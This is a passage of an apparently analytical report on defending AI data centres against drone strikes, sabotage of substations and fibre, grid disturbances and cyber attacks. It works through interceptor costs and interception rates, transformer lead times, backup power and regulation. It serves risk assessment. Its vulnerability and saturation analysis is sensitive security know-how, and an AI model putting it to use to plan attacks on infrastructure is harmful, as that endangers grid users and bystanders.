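| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | About 110 | Ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, aircraft, drones | Few in stock, slow to replace |
| Air-to-air missiles (AIM-9, AMRAAM) | $0.5–1 million | 14–29 | Aircraft, cruise missiles, drones | An aircraft carries only a few |
| Coyote | About $100,000 (2024) | About 3 | Drones | Still costs more than its target |
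| APKWS rocket | About $35,000 | About 1 | Drones | Demand exceeds supply; the air-launched version needs an aircraft in the air |
| Interceptor drone | $1,000–3,000 | Under 0.1 | Mainly propeller-driven drones | Needs skilled pilots |
| Gun | Low | Well under 1 | Drones and some missiles at close range | Acts very late, covers a small area |
| Jamming | Almost nothing | Near 0 | Drones that depend on radio or satellite signals | Little effect on autonomous drones |
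| Laser | Under $5 (maker's claim) | Near 0 | Drones at short range | Hard to mass-produce and maintain |
| Microwave weapon | Low; reusable | Near 0 | Several drones at once | Not yet in wide service |

The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's depends on the price of the drone. If a Shahed costs $7,000, an APKWS rocket costs five times as much and a Patriot more than 550 times as much. If a Shahed costs $70,000, the rocket costs half as much and the Patriot about 56 times as much. Interceptor drones cost less than the Shahed at either price, even if it takes two of them to bring it down.

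Defenders in actual campaigns have sometimes faced cost ratios near the worst in the table. In January and February 2024 the US Navy shot down more than 70 Houthi drones in the Red Sea. The Hoover Institution estimates that the missiles used cost $140 million and the drones $2 million, a ratio of 70 to 1.

### The crew that has to be there

These prices exclude what the defender spends before anyone fires. The defender has to be able to detect, recognise and respond to a drone within minutes at any time, which takes sensors, launchers, communications, spare parts and, above all, people. Even Ukraine, which builds up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, doesn't have enough pilots who can fly the fastest ones, according to an analyst quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems.

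Reliable figures for the cost of defending a single site are scarce. In March 2025 the US Marine Corps gave the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $642 million to install counter-drone systems at its bases. In September the US Army signed a $5.04 billion contract with Raytheon for Coyote interceptors, launchers and radars until 2033. Neither sum can be converted into a price per site. Anduril's systems are also meant to stop drones in the two smallest of the US military's five classes, and a Shahed is too heavy to fall into either class.

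Wages are a fixed cost, and a rough calculation suggests that they far exceed the cost of interceptors. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post always staffed takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, or about five once they take leave. Suppose a site needs ten people on duty, and therefore 50 on the payroll, at $100,000 each a year. Wages then come to $5 million a year, excluding equipment such as radar. If 20 drones attack once that year and the crew fires one $3,000 interceptor at each, the interceptors cost $60,000 and the drones cost the attacker $700,000. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is about 0.09 for interceptors alone and about 7 with wages included. The staffing and pay are assumptions, but wages would exceed the cost of interceptors under any plausible figures.

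A country at war spreads this cost over many interceptions. Ukraine's P1-Sun interceptors had brought down more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones by late April 2026. A crew in Virginia might go ten years without firing, so Ukrainian prices per shot are a poor guide to what an American data centre would pay.

Automation may lower the wage bill. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) reports that an American start-up is offering data centres interceptor drones that are stored in sealed containers on site and launch automatically when sensors identify a threat. The company hoped to begin trial deliveries in the third quarter of 2026. The article does not mention a price or any test against a real attack.

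The cost of defence also depends on the weapon's range. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* explains that a warship escorting merchant vessels needs expensive long-range missiles, because cheap short-range ones protect only the ship itself. A data centre doesn't move, so a short-range weapon can be enough to protect it. But that weapon doesn't protect the neighbouring site, which has to pay for its own crew.

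### How many drones get through

Suppose again that 20 drones attack one site, and that the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average, two drones get through (20 × 0.1). The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one reaches the site is about 88 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 20, the defence would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each one.

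Defenders combine several kinds of defence to try to stop more drones. If jamming stops 70 per cent of the drones and interceptors then stop 70 per cent of the rest, together they stop 91 per cent. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says defenders already combine radar and acoustic sensors, jamming, guns, interceptor drones and missiles, because no single defence is enough.

The weak point of this arithmetic is its assumption that the weapons succeed or fail independently. All the weapons at a site may rely on the same radar, tired crew and stock of ammunition, and fog makes every drone that night harder to hit. Ukraine's results against jet-powered drones depend on the weather, the intensity of the attack and the supply of missiles, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*.

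This kind of dependence makes it more likely that every drone is stopped, but it also lets more through on the worst nights. Suppose a defence stops 98 per cent of drones on four nights out of five and only 58 per cent on the fifth, when there is fog or the missiles have run low. It still stops 90 per cent on average. The chance that it stops all 20 drones in an attack is about 53 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if each drone had a 90 per cent chance of being stopped every night. But on the bad night, an average of more than eight get through. An operator with duplicate equipment could probably cope with two hits on each of four nights more easily than with eight at once.

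Saturation more clearly hurts the defender. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) takes equations that the naval researcher Wayne Hughes developed for missile exchanges between fleets and applies them to drones. In these equations, a defence can handle a certain number of incoming weapons, and even a weaker opponent can win by sending more than that. Suppose the crew at a site has time to engage 15 drones and stops 90 per cent of those. If the attacker sends 15, an average of 1.5 get through. If the attacker sends a third more, or 20, the average rises more than fourfold to 6.5, because the crew has no time to engage the last five.

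### What Ukraine and the Emirates report

Ukraine's General Staff says its forces destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in October 2026, or 75 per cent. They destroyed 89 per cent of conventional Shaheds and 66 per cent of jet-powered ones, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. In the CSIS data from 2022 to 2024, before jet-powered models were common, about 90 per cent of Shaheds failed to reach their targets.

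Results were better in the week of 22 to 28 November, when the General Staff claimed that Ukraine stopped 83 per cent of all drones and 77.4 per cent of jets (UA.NEWS, *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*). The overall figure isn't quite comparable with October's, because it includes decoys, which do little harm if they get through. By the count in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), the defenders failed to stop 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones. Jets made up about 60 per cent of the launches and nearly 80 per cent of the drones that got through. The next night, Ukraine stopped only 101 of 140 drones, or 72 per cent.

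The United Arab Emirates claims a higher interception rate. In the first days of the war, its defence ministry counted 689 Iranian drones, of which its forces intercepted 645 and 44 came down in the country, according to Al Jundi's *Ministry of Defence*. Hit 96.7, an Emirati radio station, reported that about a week into the war the country had detected 1,422 drones and intercepted 1,342, or 94 per cent. A later announcement in the newspaper Aletihad says that air defences had "engaged" 2,221 drones but does not give the number intercepted.

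The gap between the two countries' claimed interception rates is smaller than it looks, because Iran sent mostly conventional Shaheds, and Ukraine claims to stop about 90 per cent of those. The table applies each claimed rate to an attack by 20 drones, on the doubtful assumption that each interception is independent of the others.

| Who claims it | Drones and period (2026) | Rate | Expected to get through, of 20 | Chance that none does |
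|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's General Staff | Jet-powered, October | 66% | 6.8 | 0.02% |
| Ukraine's General Staff | Jet-powered, 22–28 November | 77% | 4.5 | 0.6% |
| Ukraine's General Staff | Conventional, October | 89% | 2.2 | 10% |
| UAE defence ministry | All drones, about the first week of the war | 94% | 1.1 | 31% |

Every figure comes from a government under attack, which wants to reassure its people and allies. Ukraine's admission that a third of the jets got through in October is easier to believe than a claim of near-perfect success would be. The Emirati rate is also plausible, but two of the 44 drones that came down in those first days presumably hit AWS data centres.

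National rates are also a poor guide to any one building, because they combine drones heading for well-defended cities with others crossing empty country. A data centre without defences nearby would do worse than the average.

### What autonomy does to jamming

A jammer can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or feed the drone false satellite-navigation data so that it flies off course. Jamming is cheap and needs no ammunition. Ukraine has relied on it increasingly to make Shaheds less accurate, because it cannot shoot them all down, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. Making a drone miss by a kilometre protects a single building almost as well as destroying the drone with a missile, but it can endanger people living nearby.

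A drone that uses a camera and a small onboard computer to recognise where it is and what it is looking at depends less on outside signals, so jamming disrupts it less. Davis expects drones to become more autonomous as computing gets cheaper and lighter, although most still leave the heavy processing to a ground station because their batteries are too weak. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are immune to radio jamming, and both sides in Ukraine use them. Their cables limit them to the area around the front, so they matter much less for a data centre hundreds of kilometres away.

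Defenders will probably have to destroy more drones physically or damage their electronics with microwaves, because jamming, one of the cheapest options in the table, will stop fewer of them. A site protected only by a jammer could have little defence.

Autonomy helps the defender too. The Octopus, an interceptor that Britain developed with Ukraine, uses image recognition to guide itself to its target in the last part of its flight. This makes a hit much more likely, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*. It should also reduce the need for highly trained pilots. Autonomy makes jamming less effective but improves cheap interceptors, and it is too early to tell which effect is larger.

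### Is the ratio the wrong comparison?

Many air-defence specialists think the cost-exchange ratio is misleading. Peter Mitchell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the defender should compare the cost of the interceptor with the loss it prevents. A $4 million missile is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew. CSIS's *Cost and Value* made the same point in 2024, using the example of an American destroyer that shot down a cruise missile with its gun. The bullets probably cost less than the missile, but the missile had come within a mile of a ship worth about $2 billion.

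This argument looks very strong for data centres. Power and cooling equipment alone for a site like Yandex's in Vladimir would cost at least $240 million, according to the Russian estimate. Firing a $3.9 million Patriot is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a loss by even 2 percentage points. The reduction needed to justify the missile would often be smaller for an AI campus worth tens of billions of dollars.

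Mitchell adds that air defence also prevents attacks, a benefit that never appears in the accounts. An enemy that expects to lose its bombers doesn't send them, and has to rely on drones and long-range missiles instead. This is surely true of countries at war. The benefit is much harder to value for a single site, because a data centre in a peaceful country goes a year without an attack even if it has no air defence.

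The argument about the relative costs of attack and defence is older than drones. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) criticises a long-standing test for American missile defence, which requires a system to be "cost-effective at the margin". This means that adding to the system must cost less than defeating the addition. Costlow accepts that cost matters but objects that critics apply this test only to missile defence and overlook what the defence is for.

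Mitchell and CSIS are right about the single shot. If only a Patriot can stop a drone approaching a data centre, the crew should fire. The cost ratio matters when the attacker can come back the next night, because the defender then needs to have interceptors left.

Patriot defence is limited by the stockpile of interceptors, which money can't quickly increase. The United States had 2,330 PAC-3 MSE missiles before the Iran war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them during it, according to CSIS figures in Small Wars Journal. By late July 2026, after fighting had resumed, CSIS analysts estimated that 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors remained, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. Among the Gulf states, the UAE and Kuwait may have used about 75 per cent of their Patriots and Bahrain 87 per cent, according to estimates by the think tank JINSA cited in The Jerusalem Post.

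Factories make around 650 PAC-3 MSE interceptors for the Patriot system a year, and half of those go to America's allies and partners. The US Army has asked for 3,203 more, but Park expects the first of them to arrive only in May 2029 and concludes in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that "the problem today isn't money; it's time". The Emirates detected 1,422 drones in just over a week, and firing one of these interceptors at each would have used more than two years of the world's production.

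Most Patriots were fired at ballistic missiles. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park sees no good alternative for stopping these except THAAD, which is also scarce. A Patriot fired at a drone can't be used against a ballistic missile later. A rule that compares each shot only with the damage it prevents ignores this, because the Patriot should be valued by what it would otherwise have protected.

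The number of sites also limits defence. If the United States divided its remaining 800 or so Patriot missiles among data centres, with 20 for each, it could protect 40 of them against one attack of 20 drones, leaving none for air bases, ports and cities. Cheap interceptors largely solve the problem of stocks, because Ukraine can build more of them in a day than the world builds Patriots in a year. But they have a short range, so each site needs its own sensors and crew, and trained people become the scarce resource instead of missiles.

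### What the attacker pays besides the drone

The $35,000 in the ratio also understates the cost of an attack, mainly because it leaves out failed drones. CSIS found that Shaheds hit their targets less than 10 per cent of the time, so each target struck cost Russia roughly $350,000. Russia accepts such losses, and *Drone Saturation* reports that it has often lost more than 75 per cent of its drones while trying to wear down Ukraine's defences. The CSIS data do not separate real Shaheds from cheap decoys, so the true cost per hit may be lower. Even at $350,000 per hit, Shaheds were Russia's cheapest way to strike a target, since its missiles cost about $1 million per hit at best.

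An attacker also has fixed costs. It needs factories, launch crews, and intelligence on what a building contains and whether a strike has damaged it. It must also protect its drones before launch. Satellite images show Russia building more than 20 drone shelters and about 40 smaller structures at one airfield in occupied Crimea, according to UA.NEWS. As with the defender's wages, the cost per drone falls as the campaign grows, which is one reason a state at war can attack more cheaply than anyone else.

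Retaliation may cost an attacker more than all its other expenses combined. Phenomenal World reports that American and Israeli aircraft have bombed plants of the company that makes the Shahed drone. If Ukraine struck Yandex in response to the attacks on Kyiv's data centres, the cost to Russia of hitting a few small internet providers includes Yandex's repair bill.

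## What can sabotage of substations and fibre do?

Attackers can also stop an AI data centre without entering the site, by cutting the power lines or fibre-optic cables that serve it or by damaging a substation. This infrastructure extends far beyond the site and usually belongs to a utility or telecoms company, so the data centre's owner can do little to guard it. Attacks on substations and power lines have left tens of thousands of people without electricity for days. But losing power or fibre usually interrupts a data centre's work without damaging its chips.

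A power cut costs a data centre far less than the destruction of its equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networking of a 1-gigawatt site cost $26 billion. If this equipment loses its value evenly over five years, it loses about $14 million a day whether or not it is running. An outage of 100 hours, about as long as Berlin's blackout in January 2026, would therefore waste about $59 million, or less than 0.2 per cent of the $38 billion that the whole site cost. Lost sales and refunds to customers would add to this and could be larger. A fire that destroyed a tenth of this equipment would cost about $2.6 billion.

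### Four attacks on the power supply

In April 2013 attackers damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, which serves Silicon Valley. ReliaMag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities* puts the damage at $15 million. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took 27 days. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) describes the attack as a turning point for the American power industry that led utilities across the country to rethink their security.

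In December 2022, attacks on two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers. After the weekend more than 33,000 still had no power, and Duke warned that the outages might last until Thursday, RTO Insider reported. The company reconnected nearly everyone by Wednesday, about four days after the attack. PG&E could supply its customers by another route and Duke apparently could not, which probably explains why the attack on PG&E caused less disruption even though it did $15 million of damage.

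Berlin had two long blackouts within four months. In September 2025 an arson attack in the south-east of the city cut power to about 50,000 customers, some of them for about 60 hours. An anonymous letter claiming responsibility named a technology park as the target, so most of the people who lost power were bystanders.

The second attack, on 3 January 2026, cut power to about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses in south-west Berlin, according to *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) by Stromnetz Berlin, which runs the city's distribution grid. RTÉ's *Power back on in Berlin after longest blackout since WWII* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people were affected. Reconnecting everyone took around 100 hours, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026), and the supply then ran over a temporary line. Stromnetz Berlin's *After an arson attack on the power grid*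 (2026) says the company added a second line within days as a safeguard, but expected the permanent repair to take months.

| Attack | Damage | Customers without power | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | 17 transformers, $15 million | Few or none | 27 days to repair the substation |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Two substations | About 45,000 | About 4 days |
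| Berlin, September 2025 | Power lines | About 50,000 | About 60 hours |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Power cables | 45,400 households, 2,200 businesses | About 100 hours; months for the permanent repair |

A large data centre might wait longer for power than these customers did, because a utility would find it much harder to improvise a big enough connection. A German household uses roughly 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so the 45,400 households in Berlin draw about 16 megawatts on average. A 1-gigawatt site needs about sixty times as much.

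The site might also have to wait for power, because a utility that has to choose will surely reconnect hospitals and care homes first. By midday on 6 January, all 74 care facilities in the affected part of Berlin had power again, while about 24,700 households did not, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026).

A large data centre, however, often has more than one grid connection and its own backup supply, while most of the households had neither. An attack on the grid nearby may therefore harm the neighbours more than the data centre.

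### Waiting for a transformer

Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and there is no list price. The US Department of Energy gave a range of $2 million to $7.5 million for 2010, before transport and installation. The International Energy Agency later found that prices had risen by about 75 per cent in real terms since 2019. Applying that rise to the older range gives $3.5 million to $13 million. This is only a rough guide, because it ignores general inflation and any price change between 2010 and 2019.

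Delivery times are a bigger problem. Song and colleagues cite the IEA's finding that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. The agency reported waits of up to four years for large transformers. A 2025 survey by Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, found an average wait of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years.

Data centres contribute to the queue, and some are finished but unconnected, according to Song and colleagues. A site that loses a transformer has to compete with these new projects for a replacement.

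If an attack destroys a $10 million transformer and leaves 100 megawatts of computing without power, the idle servers and networking lose about $1.4 million in value a day. After a week, the loss is about equal to the price of the transformer. If the replacement takes two years, the loss is about $1 billion.

A spare transformer could avoid most of that. If it costs $1 million a year to own and store, and saves nearly the whole two-year wait, it is worth having when the yearly chance of such a loss is above about 0.1 per cent. The true threshold is probably higher, because few operators depend on a single transformer, and an operator facing a two-year wait would move its chips to another site long before the wait ended. Utilities also keep some spares and share them with each other.

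Damage to seventeen transformers at Metcalf put the substation out of action for 27 days rather than years, presumably because PG&E could repair much of the equipment instead of replacing it. Replacement can be harder, because large transformers often differ in voltage and size, so a neighbour's spare may not fit, and moving one that weighs hundreds of tonnes takes planning. A suitable spare nearby may therefore help a site more than a better fence around the substation.

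### What backup power covers

A data centre's batteries normally last only a few minutes, long enough for its diesel generators to start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site for its ratings, and many operators keep enough for a day or two. All three blackouts in the table lasted longer than 48 hours, so a site with two days of fuel would have needed a delivery each time.

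Diesel deliveries are routine for a small data centre but would be very difficult for a huge one. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 1 gigawatt for a day takes about 6 million litres, or 200 tankers of 30,000 litres each. Local hospitals and water companies may also be ordering fuel at the same time.

Full backup may not be worth buying for every AI data centre. Suppose generators for a 1-gigawatt site cost $700 million and idle equipment costs $14 million a day. To pay for themselves, the generators would have to prevent about 50 days of outage over their lifetime, or about twelve blackouts as long as Berlin's. An operator that only trains models could reasonably decide to let the chips stop, as long as cooling and storage have enough power to shut down safely. An operator that guarantees service to customers would lose much more from each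 hour of outage, so the generators are probably worth buying.

Sabotage is also only one cause of outages. *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped 2,660 American data centres and found that many are in areas that had frequent and long power cuts between 2014 and 2022. The outage data are by county, so they don't show how often any particular site lost power. An owner who buys generators because of storms gets protection against sabotage at no extra cost, and the generators also help if a cyber attack on power controls causes an outage.

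| Source of power | What it covers | For how long | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Short disturbances; the gap before generators start | Minutes | Their own charge |
| Diesel generators | Loss of the grid | Often a day or two on stored fuel | Deliveries after that |
| Second grid connection | Loss of one connection | Indefinitely | The rest of the grid |
| On-site gas power station | Loss of the grid, or all normal supply | As long as gas arrives | A gas pipeline and the plant itself |

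Some AI data centres go further and generate their own power all the time, which grid operators now encourage. Since December 2025, EirGrid, which runs Ireland's grid, has required data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes or more (about 10 megawatts) to provide generation on site or nearby, according to Song and colleagues. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., plans a faster connection process for projects that bring their own supply.

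An on-site power station reduces the risk from an attack on a distant substation, but the site then depends on fuel. A site can store diesel in a tank, but most gas plants burn gas as it arrives by pipeline and would stop soon after an interruption. A single event can also disable both the grid and the gas supply, even if they were supposed to be independent, which is called a common-cause failure. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas cut gas production just as power stations needed more gas, and the power cuts that followed stopped some gas equipment that ran on electricity.

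The power station is also a target. It stands inside the fence, where guards can keep out vandals, but a military attack on the site could hit both the station and the nearby servers. Several smaller generating units are probably safer than a single large one, because the site keeps part of its supply if one unit stops. A backup grid connection would also help, though the owner would then pay for two supplies.

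### When data centres leave the grid all at once

Backup power protects a data centre but can cause problems for other grid users. On the evening of 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The voltage dipped several times, each for less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection worked as intended. Even so, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power at almost the same time.

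According to NERC's *Incident Review*, the data centres' own controls, not the utility, disconnected them to protect the computers and cooling from unstable power. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability rules for the American grid.) Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate loads, drawing between 2 and 85 megawatts each. The controls kept many of them on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand, and about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

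Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. When a large amount of demand disappears, power stations are producing too much, and frequency and voltage rise. If they rise far enough, they can damage equipment or make power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which can cause a blackout. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of so much demand.

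The 2024 event was not dangerous in itself. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7 per cent above normal before operators brought it down.

But these events are getting bigger. PJM puts another, on 17 February 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts left the grid in the same part of Virginia, the largest such event PJM has experienced. That is about a third of the data-centre capacity that Song and colleagues list for the whole state.

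The 2026 event had a second stage. A mechanical failure took a line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected. Losing so much demand raised the voltage, which made another 1,099 megawatts disconnect, according to PJM. The two figures add up to more than 3,800, perhaps because some load had already returned. Operators reduced generation and rebalanced the system within nine minutes, inside the 30-minute limit.

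Equipment failures started the 2024 and 2026 events, and the only customers that lost power were data centres with backup. A deliberate attack on a line could start the same sequence, and the response would be larger than the damage to the line suggests. Its size would depend on settings inside privately owned data centres, which the grid operator doesn't control.

Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, says the likely cause was voltage ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a short disturbance. The chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. Wind and solar farms had a similar problem, and in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for them.

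The United States now plans mandatory rules for data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, ordered NERC to write standards for computational loads such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) adds that NERC must also change its procedures so that it can register the companies responsible for these loads. Until now, NERC's standards have not applied to these companies. The first set is due by 31 December 2026, but PJM does not expect the ride-through requirements until 2027.

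Other grid operators have acted sooner. Of the nine that Song and colleagues compare, five, including those in Texas, Denmark and France, already apply a ride-through requirement to large loads. Some also limit how fast demand may change. A sudden return of demand can disrupt the grid as much as a sudden drop. Alberta's limit is 10 megawatts a minute, so a 1-gigawatt site would need 100 minutes to return to full power. Under Denmark's limit of 60 megawatts a minute, it would need about 17 minutes.

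An owner has little reason to solve this problem voluntarily. Staying connected through a disturbance puts the owner's equipment at slightly more risk, or requires better equipment, while most of the benefit goes to other users of the grid. A rule therefore seems justified even though no such event has yet caused a blackout.

### The American rule on substation security

After Metcalf, FERC also ordered a rule on physical attacks, which it approved in November 2014. The rule, NERC standard CIP-014, covers certain high-voltage substations and the control centres that run them.

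FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) sets out six requirements. Owners must first identify any substations that could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures within an interconnection (one of the large grids that run at a single frequency) if an attack disabled them. An independent expert must check the list. If another company runs the control centre of a listed substation, the owner must tell that company. The owner and any such company must then assess the threats to their listed sites, write and carry out a security plan, and have an independent expert review the assessment and the plan. They may reject the expert's advice, but must record why.

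The rule is meant to protect the grid as a whole rather than individual customers. It would not usually cover a substation that supplies one data centre, because its loss would be a local problem. It probably would not cover the two in Moore County either, whose loss left 45,000 customers without power for days while the wider grid kept running. It also does not cover power stations or place any duty on data centre owners. Federal rules are therefore unlikely to protect the substation nearest a data centre.

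As data centres expand, more substations may meet the test, because one that feeds several gigawatts of computing could disrupt the wider grid if all that demand disappeared at once. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many would qualify for this reason, and a public list would help attackers more than anyone else.

In December 2022, the month of the Moore County attacks, FERC asked NERC to examine whether the rule was adequate. NERC advised against extending it to more substations, which a security specialist quoted by Utility Dive called "curious". NERC also rejected a uniform minimum level of protection for all substations, arguing that it would not address the threats to each site.

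NERC's position is reasonable for preventing a grid collapse, since the United States has tens of thousands of transmission substations and most could fail without causing a collapse. It is much less reassuring for a town or data centre that depends on one of those substations.

The latest revision of the rule does not broaden it, although ReliaMag's guide describes regulators as working to do so after Moore County. NERC's board adopted the revision in June 2026 and sent it to FERC for approval in July. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, explains that some companies had done their risk assessments inconsistently or without enough technical evidence. The new version would make them document their methods, run more thorough simulations and consider attacks on facilities that are close together. The requirements for security plans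 would stay much the same.

In May 2026 FERC estimated that 511 companies each spend 32 hours and $2,032.64 a year on the required reporting and record-keeping, or about $1.04 million in total. This excludes guards, walls and cameras. PG&E's response to the Metcalf attack is a better guide to what protection costs. It planned to spend $100 million over three years on substation security, nearly seven times the cost of the damage. That may still have been sensible, because PG&E was protecting several substations and another attack might have caused a long blackout in Silicon Valley.

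### Cuts to fibre, on land and at sea

Fibre is easier to repair than a substation. A crew that can reach a cut cable on land can usually rejoin it within hours, or within a day or two if the damage is extensive. Meanwhile, the operator can reroute traffic if it has another cable with spare capacity.

In the early hours of 29 July 2024, during the Paris Olympics, vandals cut long-distance fibre cables in several parts of France in a coordinated attack. It disrupted SFR, Free and other providers, and some customers lost their connection or found it slow, though not in Paris. The attack took planning in several regions but caused only local faults, because the operators could reroute traffic.

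Theft and vandalism are far more common in the United States. Telecoms trade associations counted 5,770 incidents between June and December 2024 and 9,770 in the first half of 2025. Together, these interrupted service for more than 9.5 million customers, or about 600 per incident. The associations want tougher penalties, and better reporting may explain part of the rise. Many thieves are looking for copper to sell and cut fibre by mistake. The figures therefore measure how often crime damages cables, rather than attempts to disable data centres.

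Damage at sea takes longer to repair, because a specialised ship has to reach the site and may have to wait for good weather or a permit. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts 150 to 200 faults in submarine cables a year, most of them from fishing and shipping accidents. Because accidents are so common, sabotage is often hard to prove.

Broken undersea cables take from days to months to repair. When a cable between Finland and Germany broke in November 2024, its owner repaired it in about ten days. Repairs to cables that broke in the Red Sea in early 2024 took several months, partly because of the conflict in Yemen. Tonga waited about five weeks for repairs after a volcanic eruption broke its only international cable in January 2022.

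Power cables at sea can take longer still to repair. In December 2024 a power link between Finland and Estonia failed along with several telecoms cables. The telecoms cables were working again within weeks, but the power link did not return to service until June 2025.

However, a broken undersea cable does not necessarily cut off a data centre. When cables failed in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic and warned customers of longer delays, not an outage.

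Duplicate cables protect much better against accidents than against sabotage. Suppose a data centre has two cables, and each is out of service for one day a year. If the failures are independent, both are out at once for about four minutes a year on average (1/365 × 1/365 of a year). If the cables share a trench, one careless digger can break both, so the second adds very little protection. A saboteur may also damage both, so a determined attacker can cause a longer outage even when the cables follow separate routes. Separate routes still force the attacker to do more and take a greater risk of arrest, and they give the repair crew a chance to restore one line quickly.

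### Which work stops

The effect of a cut depends on what the data centre is doing. A training run at a single site can usually continue if the fibre fails, because its chips exchange data over cables inside the site and the training data can be stored there too. Staff elsewhere may be unable to monitor the run, and copying checkpoints to another site has to wait. If power fails and there is no backup, the run stops. With a checkpoint every hour, it loses half an hour of work on average, worth about $300,000 in equipment time at a 1-gigawatt site, plus the time until power returns.

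A training run spread across several sites depends on the fibre between them, just as a single-site run depends on its internal network. If a link fails, the sites can't combine their results over it, so they have to wait, use a slower route or carry on separately for a while. How long they can work separately depends on the training method.

Serving a model to users is the work most sensitive to a fibre cut, because requests can't reach the chips and answers can't get out, even if the chips still work. It is also the easiest work to move. Another site with a copy of the model and spare capacity can take over within minutes.

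| Work | Power fails and there is no backup | Every fibre route fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training in one data centre | Stops; resumes from the last checkpoint | Usually continues, without remote monitoring or off-site copies |
| Training across several sites | The affected site drops out; the others wait or carry on without it | The sites can't combine results; they wait or work separately for a time |
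| Service to users | Stops at that site; other sites may take over | Stops at that site although the chips still run; other sites may take over |

An operator that only trains models at one site should worry more about losing electricity than losing fibre, and can accept some outages of either. An operator that sells a service needs both, and would probably gain more from spare capacity at another site than from guarding its power or fibre lines.

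## Do cyber attacks and insiders change the balance?

An intruder on another continent can sometimes shut down equipment through the computers that control it, and an employee with the right password may be able to do the same. Both can cost an attacker less than a drone strike, and one piece of malicious software may work at many sites. But the damage tends to be less lasting than damage from a physical attack. The recent attacks on power and building controls discussed below mostly caused short interruptions or spoiled goods, and none of them hit an AI data centre.

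### Why the fence and the firewall belong in one plan

Computers run a data centre's cooling, backup power, fire suppression and door locks. Engineers call these computers operational technology, to distinguish them from the servers that handle data. Bloomberg Government describes them as a neglected layer. Different teams often manage the servers, the building and the guards.

An attacker can choose whichever route is cheapest. Suppose breaking into a site would cost $500,000 and a remote attack would cost $100,000. If a better fence doubled the cost of breaking in, the cheapest attack would still cost $100,000. An attacker can also combine the two routes. Hacking the locks makes a break-in easier, and someone inside the building may reach computers that have no internet connection. A company that plans for each threat separately can easily miss these effects.

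Many of these systems are poorly protected. The security company Claroty analysed more than 750,000 devices in large data centres and found that 88 per cent of building management systems communicate over insecure protocols and 40 per cent run outdated software, according to SecuriThings' *The chiller doesn't get a security budget*. In 2022 another security company, Cyble, found 20,000 data-centre management tools that anyone could reach over the internet, many with their factory passwords, according to LineaEDP's *Cybersecurity dei data center*. SC Media's *New research reveals physical system vulnerabilities in data centers* reported in June 2026 that Claroty had also found serious flaws in backup-power and climate controllers that data centres commonly use.

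Both companies sell protection against these weaknesses, and finding a weakness doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. An insecure protocol matters much less on a network that outsiders can't reach.

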